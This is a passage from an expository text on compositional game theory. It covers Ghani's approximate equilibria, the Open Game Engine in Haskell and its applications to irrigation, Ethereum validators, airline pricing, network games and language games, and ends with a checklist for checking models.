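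T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_εG ⊗ T_εH,

provided, again, that moves can be told apart.

If a single nearby payoff table makes a pair of moves optimal, the part of that table each player faces is also nearby. Conversely, if each player has a separate nearby payoff function, the modeller can fit both into one table because they change different numbers. One changes the first player's payoffs with the second player's move fixed, and the other changes the second player's payoffs with the first player's move fixed.

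For (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect needs a context in which C and D both give a payoff of 2.5. The combined table follows.

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| **First player: D** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

No entry has changed by more than 1/2, and (C, C) is an exact equilibrium of this table. Ghani calls the result surprising because there was no guarantee that the approximate equilibria of a product would form a product.

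For sequential play, Ghani proves that every equilibrium of T_ε(H∘G) is an equilibrium of T_εH∘T_εG, but doubts that the converse can be proved. A small example shows that the converse is false.

Let G be a player who picks a or b to maximise a number. Let H be a component without players. It hides the move from the outside world, receives a number r from the outside world, and returns r + 1 to the player after a and r after b.

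- **Approximating the whole.** The outside world supplies a single number r. Changing r changes the payoffs of a and b equally, so a stays ahead by 1. The move b is not an equilibrium of T_ε(H∘G) for any ε, however large.
- **Approximating the parts.** H has no players, so approximation leaves it unchanged. The player in G faces a payoff of r + 1 for a and r for b, a gap of 1, so T_εG accepts b at ε = 1/2.

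Approximating the whole game allows for errors only in what comes from outside it, so it treats the bonus, a fixed term of the contract inside H, as exact. Approximating G on its own allows for errors in everything the player receives, including the bonus. The right choice depends on whether the modeller is sure of the bonus. Approximating the parts finds every approximate equilibrium of the whole, but may also find extra ones.

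### Components that magnify differences

The result for sequential play depends on a condition on lenses. For every observation x, the backward function u must satisfy

|u(x, r) − u(x, r′)| ≤ |r − r′|,

so it may shrink a difference between two payoffs but not enlarge it. Ghani calls such lenses short. A tax of one fifth meets the condition, as does a fixed fine.

Using the same ε for a whole game and for its parts can miss approximate equilibria of the whole. Suppose the outside world pays 1 euro for a and 0.90 for b, and a lens converts this into cents for the player. If payoffs may shift by up to ε = 0.05 euros, b is an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, because both payoffs could be 0.95. But the player compares 100 with 90, so approximating the player's component alone accepts b only once ε reaches 5. Converting ε into cents along with the money fixes this example. Ghani warns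 that, in general, small departures from optimality could grow into large changes elsewhere in the system.

The lens that adds up the payments of two retailers also fails. If each payment is off by ε, the sum can be off by 2ε. Ghani notes that one could measure the distance between two lists in other ways, such as adding the differences instead of taking the largest. Addition would then pass, but copying one payoff to two players would fail, because the distance would include the same error twice.

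Short lenses also explain why Ghani's maps carry optimality backwards. Suppose a map translates payoffs for G′ into payoffs for G. If T_εG accepts a strategy, that strategy is optimal for some nearby payoff function for G, but this function may not be the translation of any payoff function for G′. We then can't conclude anything from a map that carries equilibria forwards. In the backwards direction, we start from a nearby payoff function for G′, which always has a translation, and shortness keeps that translation within ε. Games with the same ends avoid this problem because their payoffs need no translation.

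### How far apart two components are

Ghani uses T_ε to define a distance between two selection functions s and s′ on the same moves and payoffs. It is the smallest ε for which T_εs′ accepts everything that s accepts and T_εs accepts everything that s′ accepts. (Strictly, it is the lower limit of such values.)

For example, a player who accepts any move within 1 of the best is at distance 1/2 from a strict maximiser, because T_½(argmax) is exactly that player's rule. A player who always picks L is infinitely far from a maximiser, because a maximiser accepts R whenever R has the higher payoff, while applying T_ε to the rule "always pick L" never makes it accept R, however large ε is.

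Two different rules can be at distance zero. One player might accept any move with a payoff less than 1 below the best, while another also accepts moves exactly 1 below it. Their rules disagree only when a move is exactly 1 below the best, and an arbitrarily small change in payoffs removes the disagreement, so the distance between the rules is zero.

Distances do not accumulate when players move simultaneously. If s is within ε of s′ and t is within ε of t′, then s ⊗ t is within ε of s′ ⊗ t′. So if a game has a hundred simultaneous movers and a modeller replaces each one by a rule at most ε away, the new game is within ε of the old one.

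Sequential play has no such guarantee. Ghani defines the distance only for selection functions and expects the definition to extend to open games. He also claims, without proof, that replacing a component in a sequence can increase the distance only by a bounded amount. If the definition carries over unchanged, the bonus example contradicts this claim. Suppose the maximiser in G is replaced by a player who accepts any move within 1 of the best, which is at distance 1/2 from the maximiser. Once H is joined to each game, the original accepts only a, and the new one accepts both a and b. Since T_ε never makes the original game accept b, the distance between the two joined games is infinite.

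After such a replacement, the modeller still has a bound that applies to each player, though not to the game as a whole. In every equilibrium of the new game, the replaced player's payoff is at most 1 below the best payoff available in the context that the other components create, and every other player's move is exactly optimal in its own context.

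## Checking models by computer, and what has been modelled

The producer and retailer game has 18 profiles, few enough to check by hand. Realistic models are much larger, and Hedges considers them impossible in practice to work through on paper and very impractical even in ordinary Haskell. Hedges, Zahn, André Videla and Sjoerd Visscher therefore built the Open Game Engine, open-source software also known as Open Games in Haskell. The CyberCat Institute's project page, *Open Game Engine*, describes it as a modelling language embedded in Haskell, in which users define games from components and then analyse them.

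### What the engine checks

The engine tests strategy profiles that the user proposes. Hedges calls it "fundamentally designed as an equilibrium checker" in the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025). By contrast, Gambit, an established game theory library, has functions that find a game's Nash equilibria.

The engine's code uses the shorter definition of an open game, which gives each strategy profile a lens and an equilibrium test. In the papers the test returns yes or no, but for a decision the software returns a record of the move played, its payoff, the best available move and the payoff that move would have given. The record also lists what the player could see and what was hidden from them.

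A modeller can use ordinary lenses and contexts for pure strategies, but for most serious models the developers use the versions from Bayesian open games, which allow random moves and private information.

According to *Symbolic Open Games*, an undated design note, the program checks each decision by trying every available move while holding all the other strategies fixed.

### A model and its output

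A user writes a model as a list of lines. Each line names an operation and has four fields for its connections: *inputs* for observations, *feedback* for coutility, *outputs* for moves and *returns* for utility. These correspond to the sets X, S, Y and R, in that order. The producer and retailer game needs two lines, shown here in simplified notation without the empty feedback fields.

```
inputs    : none
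operation : decision "producer", options 2, 5
outputs   : price
returns   : price * quantity

inputs    : price
operation : decision "retailer", options 0, 1, 2
outputs   : quantity
returns   : revenue(quantity) - price * quantity
```

The producer's payoff uses the quantity, which the retailer chooses only on the next line. The modeller can refer to the quantity before that line because payoffs travel backwards and the software connects the wires.

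The user then supplies a strategy for each decision. Suppose the producer charges 5 and the retailer plans to buy two units at price 2 and one at price 5. Both decisions pass, so the engine would return an empty list:

```
[]
```

If the producer charges 2 and the retailer keeps the same plan, the list would contain one record:

```
player          : producer
strategy        : 2 with probability 1
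payoff          : 4
optimal move    : 5
optimal payoff  : 5
```

The retailer has no record because its decision passes the equilibrium test. The low-price equilibrium with the empty threat would also produce an empty list, since the engine tests for Nash equilibrium.

### Farmers who share water

*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) includes output from the engine for a model of irrigation in Nepal. Farmers along a canal take water in turn, so those upstream can leave too little for those downstream. Each farmer either "cracks" the gate open and takes 2 units, or "floods" the field and takes up to 5. In one version a monitor can work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. A working monitor receives 20% of the water each farmer takes, and a farmer who floods loses another 70%.

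The output below is for three farmers and 10 units of water.

| Monitor | Farmers' moves, in order | Engine's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | crack, crack, crack | all three fail: each gets 2 and could get 5 |
| none | flood, flood, flood | passes |
| none | flood, flood, crack | passes, because no water reaches the third farmer |
| works | crack, crack, crack | passes |
| works | crack, crack, flood | the third farmer fails: gets 0.5 and could get 1.6 |
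| shirks | flood, flood, flood | the monitor fails: gets 0 and could get 2 |

Frey and colleagues tried several such rules and found that none made equal sharing stable on its own. They needed a combination of incentives to get a unique equilibrium, in which every farmer takes the same amount. They point out that this holds for one season, while real farmers face the same problem every year. The models have at most five decisions with two options each.

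In one variant with four farmers and 8 units of water, the farmer at the top of the canal is also the monitor. The modellers had the engine test all 32 profiles, and it returned only one, in which this farmer works as monitor and everyone cracks. But the engine tests this farmer's two decisions separately. With the paper's pay and fines, this farmer gets the following totals when the other three crack.

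| | Farmer 1 cracks | Farmer 1 floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer 1 works as monitor** | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| **Farmer 1 shirks** | 2 | 5 |

Changing either decision alone lowers the farmer's total, but changing both raises it from 2.2 to 5, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium if one person makes both decisions. This is the problem of the two switches, occurring in a published model. It does not arise if the last farmer is the monitor, because only 2 units are left by then, and shirking while flooding would give that farmer 2 instead of 2.2.

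Frey and colleagues also model a market for carbon dioxide permits and a choice between ways of paying a farm worker. The four stages of the permit market are the first allocation of permits, production, resale and a second round of production. In the other model, based on work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, a decision-maker picks a fixed wage or payment by output, and a landlord and a worker then play the chosen game. The paper describes how the parts of both models connect but does not report equilibria.

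The paper claims that its approach makes large games easier to write down, compare and change. For example, in a game with three farmers and a monitor, a new cost of monitoring changes the payoffs in 8 of the 16 outcomes of a payoff table, but only one number in the engine. The paper states that it offers no new equilibria and no faster way to find them.

### Blockchains, auctions and air fares

Much of the applied work concerns Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared record maintained by many computers. At each step one participant, the proposer, may add a block of entries, and others, the validators, vote on which block is the latest valid one. The proposer and validators earn rewards if later votes support their choices.

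The CyberCat Institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) analyses a simplified version with one proposer and two validators. Players receive the reward for a choice only in the next round, so the analysis supplies it through the context, along with the current state of the chain. The strategy profile in which everyone follows the rules passes the equilibrium check.

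The analysts then assume that the previous proposer deliberately sent a block late. The validators now see two blocks without votes, one honest and one from the attacker.

| What the validators do | Result |
|---|---|
| both vote for the honest block | passes |
| both vote for the attacker's block | passes |
| each picks a block at random | fails |

The attack can therefore succeed in equilibrium, so the model reproduces a known weakness in an earlier version of Ethereum's protocol. The last row is harder to interpret. According to the post, validators who pick at random may contradict each other and lose their reward. But in a symmetric coordination game, two fair coin tosses are an equilibrium, because each option then has the same expected payoff. The failure must come from some difference in how the model rewards the two blocks, such as its treatment of split votes.

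The model does not explain why a proposer would send a block late, because the analysts built the late block into it. The engine represents time only as the order of moves, and the post describes timing choices as a challenge for it.

Another project concerns the market in which specialist builders assemble Ethereum blocks and bid to have a proposer use them. In *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022), 20squares asked whether one builder could come to dominate this market and whether other auction formats would help. The team later released a model that simulates several formats and checks bidding strategies. The announcement does not answer either question.

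The engine can also help train players if it returns a payoff instead of a yes-or-no result and a separate program adjusts the strategy to raise that payoff. In an early test, Hedges rebuilt an environmental model in which players invest to keep a prosperous state from collapsing. The results matched those of an earlier Matlab program, but after 200 repetitions the memory that the optics carry had grown to about 5 gigabytes. Tweag (2022) describes a later library, Learning Games, which uses the engine's notation and links it to standard reinforcement learning software.

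In 2025, the CyberCat Institute reported six months of work with a major airline on ticket prices that respond to a competitor's. Connecting flights make this market a natural candidate for composition. If the competitor's strategy is fixed, the program learns a best response, with strong guarantees that the method converges. Few such guarantees exist if both airlines learn at once, though Hedges says the method usually works well. The post includes no results on prices or revenue.

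### Games on networks

In a network game, each player's payoff depends only on their own and their neighbours' choices. Di Lavore, Hedges and Sobociński (2020), in *Compositional modelling of network games*, build such games from pieces of the network. This work is mathematical and involves no software.

They describe a large class of network games with four ingredients: a set X of choices, a set M of summaries with a way ⊕ of adding them up, a function f: X → M, and a function g: X × M → ℝ. Player i's payoff is

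g(xᵢ, the ⊕-sum of f(xⱼ) over all neighbours j).

In the majority game, for example, players choose Y or N and want to agree with at least half of their neighbours. The function f turns a choice into a vote, (1, 0) for Y or (0, 1) for N, and ⊕ adds the votes. The function g gives 1 if the player's choice has at least as many votes as the other choice, and 0 otherwise. In a game about shared investment, ⊕ takes the minimum instead, because the smallest investment nearby limits each player's benefit.

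The main theorem is that a modeller gets the same game whether they join two pieces of a network and then turn the result into a game, or turn each piece into a game and then join the games. For a complete network, the resulting game is the ordinary network game with its usual best responses.

Equilibria are harder to combine. Suppose four players in a line, A–B–C–D, play the majority game. A's only neighbour is B, so the two must agree in equilibrium, and so must C and D. If we cut the line in the middle, each half has two equilibria, YY and NN. All four combinations are equilibria of the whole line, because B still agrees with half of its neighbours when C differs. If we instead cut the line into four single players, each accepts either choice when alone, but only four of the 16 combinations are equilibria of the line. Di Lavore and colleagues say that there is a method for building the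 majority game's equilibria from those of its parts if the modeller divides the network in the right way, but that there is none for network games in general.

### Sentences as games

In *Towards Functorial Language-Games*, Hedges and Lewis (2018) turn sentences into open games. Their example comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling out for stones and an assistant bringing them.

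In the sentence "bring large slabs", "slabs" is a component without players that outputs the set of all slabs, and "large" keeps only the large ones. "Bring" contains the builder, who chooses an order and is satisfied if the response is to bring something from the remaining set. Joining the words gives an open game that still lacks an assistant. Hedges and Lewis add one who picks the action that best fits the order, according to a fixed scoring rule.

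A profile is an equilibrium if the assistant responds to the chosen order by bringing a large slab and no other action fits that order better. The builder therefore uses whatever words the assistant understands. The model does not explain how they came to share a language, because the assistant's understanding is already built into the scoring rule.

The grammar also causes a problem, because words that come earlier in the sentence act earlier in the game, so the player in "bring" cannot observe "slabs". Hedges and Lewis avoid this by giving "slabs" no players, which lets the builder anticipate it perfectly. They call the dependence on word order awkward and say it is unclear whether a game should follow grammar so closely. The paper shows that the construction is possible but does not test it on real language.

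### The case for the method, and against it

Reuse is the best-supported advantage. The Ethereum model of a single round has six components, and the attack version needed only one more component and one more input. The irrigation variants all use the same component for a farmer's plot. To change how validators earn their rewards, the developers edit one component, and the rest of the model stays the same as long as that component's connections don't change.

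The engine also shows what each player observes. In the irrigation output, the field for what a farmer observes is empty, so these farmers choose without seeing the water level or whether the monitor is working. A reader who finds this unrealistic can see which wire to add. The program does not compile if a component that takes a list of votes is given a price. The compiler cannot catch a profit sent in place of a payment, because both are numbers.

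The software uses Haskell, which *Symbolic Open Games* calls intimidating for many users, and a modeller also has to understand coutility to connect the parts correctly. BlockScience's *Interoperability* describes an alternative in Python, a modelling language whose components have the same four ends as open games. About 100 lines of code extract the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma and pass it to Nashpy, a separate program that finds the equilibria.

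Trying every move is also impossible when a player has too many. A program on a blockchain may accept any whole number of up to 256 binary digits, about 10⁷⁷ values. *Symbolic Open Games* proposes leaving the move as an unknown and using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, to search for a move with a higher payoff. If no decision has such a move, the profile is an equilibrium. According to the note, translating all of Haskell for such a solver is infeasible, so modellers would have to use a smaller language.

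Continuous choices raise the same difficulty, and a short list of options can leave out better ones. Suppose the producer can charge any price, and the retailer buys two units at prices up to 3, one unit at prices above 3 and up to 6, and none above 6. The producer earns 6 at price 3 or price 6, but only 5 at price 5. Price 5 passed the earlier test only because the list contained no other price above 2. In Ghani's theory, price 5 is still an approximate equilibrium choice, with tolerance 1/2, but the engine's output for the short list doesn't show that the producer could earn more.

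Economists have taken up the method only to a limited extent. Bolt and colleagues acknowledged that the 2018 framework was not expressive enough for many economic applications, and they developed the Bayesian theory to address this. Even so, Hedges or Zahn took part in nearly all the applications above, including those of 20squares and the CyberCat Institute. Interest from other groups has come mostly from computer science, where *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) presents open games as one use of such diagrams. Most of the published criticism comes from the developers. Frey and colleagues concede that ordinary game theory can already express all of these models, which is probably the first objection an economist would raise. They reply that being able to write and change large models easily is valuable in itself, but the evidence for this so far consists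 of small examples.

### Judging a finished model

An empty list from the engine means only that no single decision on the path of play can be improved, given the payoffs and options in the model. A reader can go through these checks before relying on an empty list.

1. Do the connected parts fit in meaning as well as in type? A wire that carries a number could carry a profit, a payment or a price, so compare what each component sends with what the next one expects.
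2. Does every player's payoff have a source? In the Ethereum model the rewards come from the next round. If the modeller forgot to supply them, every move would pay the same and every profile would pass. It helps to try a profile that should obviously fail.
3. Does the model treat each person as one player? List the decisions that belong to the same person and, where the numbers are small, test changes to several of them at once, as with the farmer who also acts as monitor.
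4. Does the result depend on something that never happens? If a threat supports the equilibrium, start the model from the point where the player would have to carry it out and run the test again there.
5. Does a small case agree with a calculation by hand? Two players with two moves each are usually enough to expose a payoff with the wrong sign or a player who sees too much.
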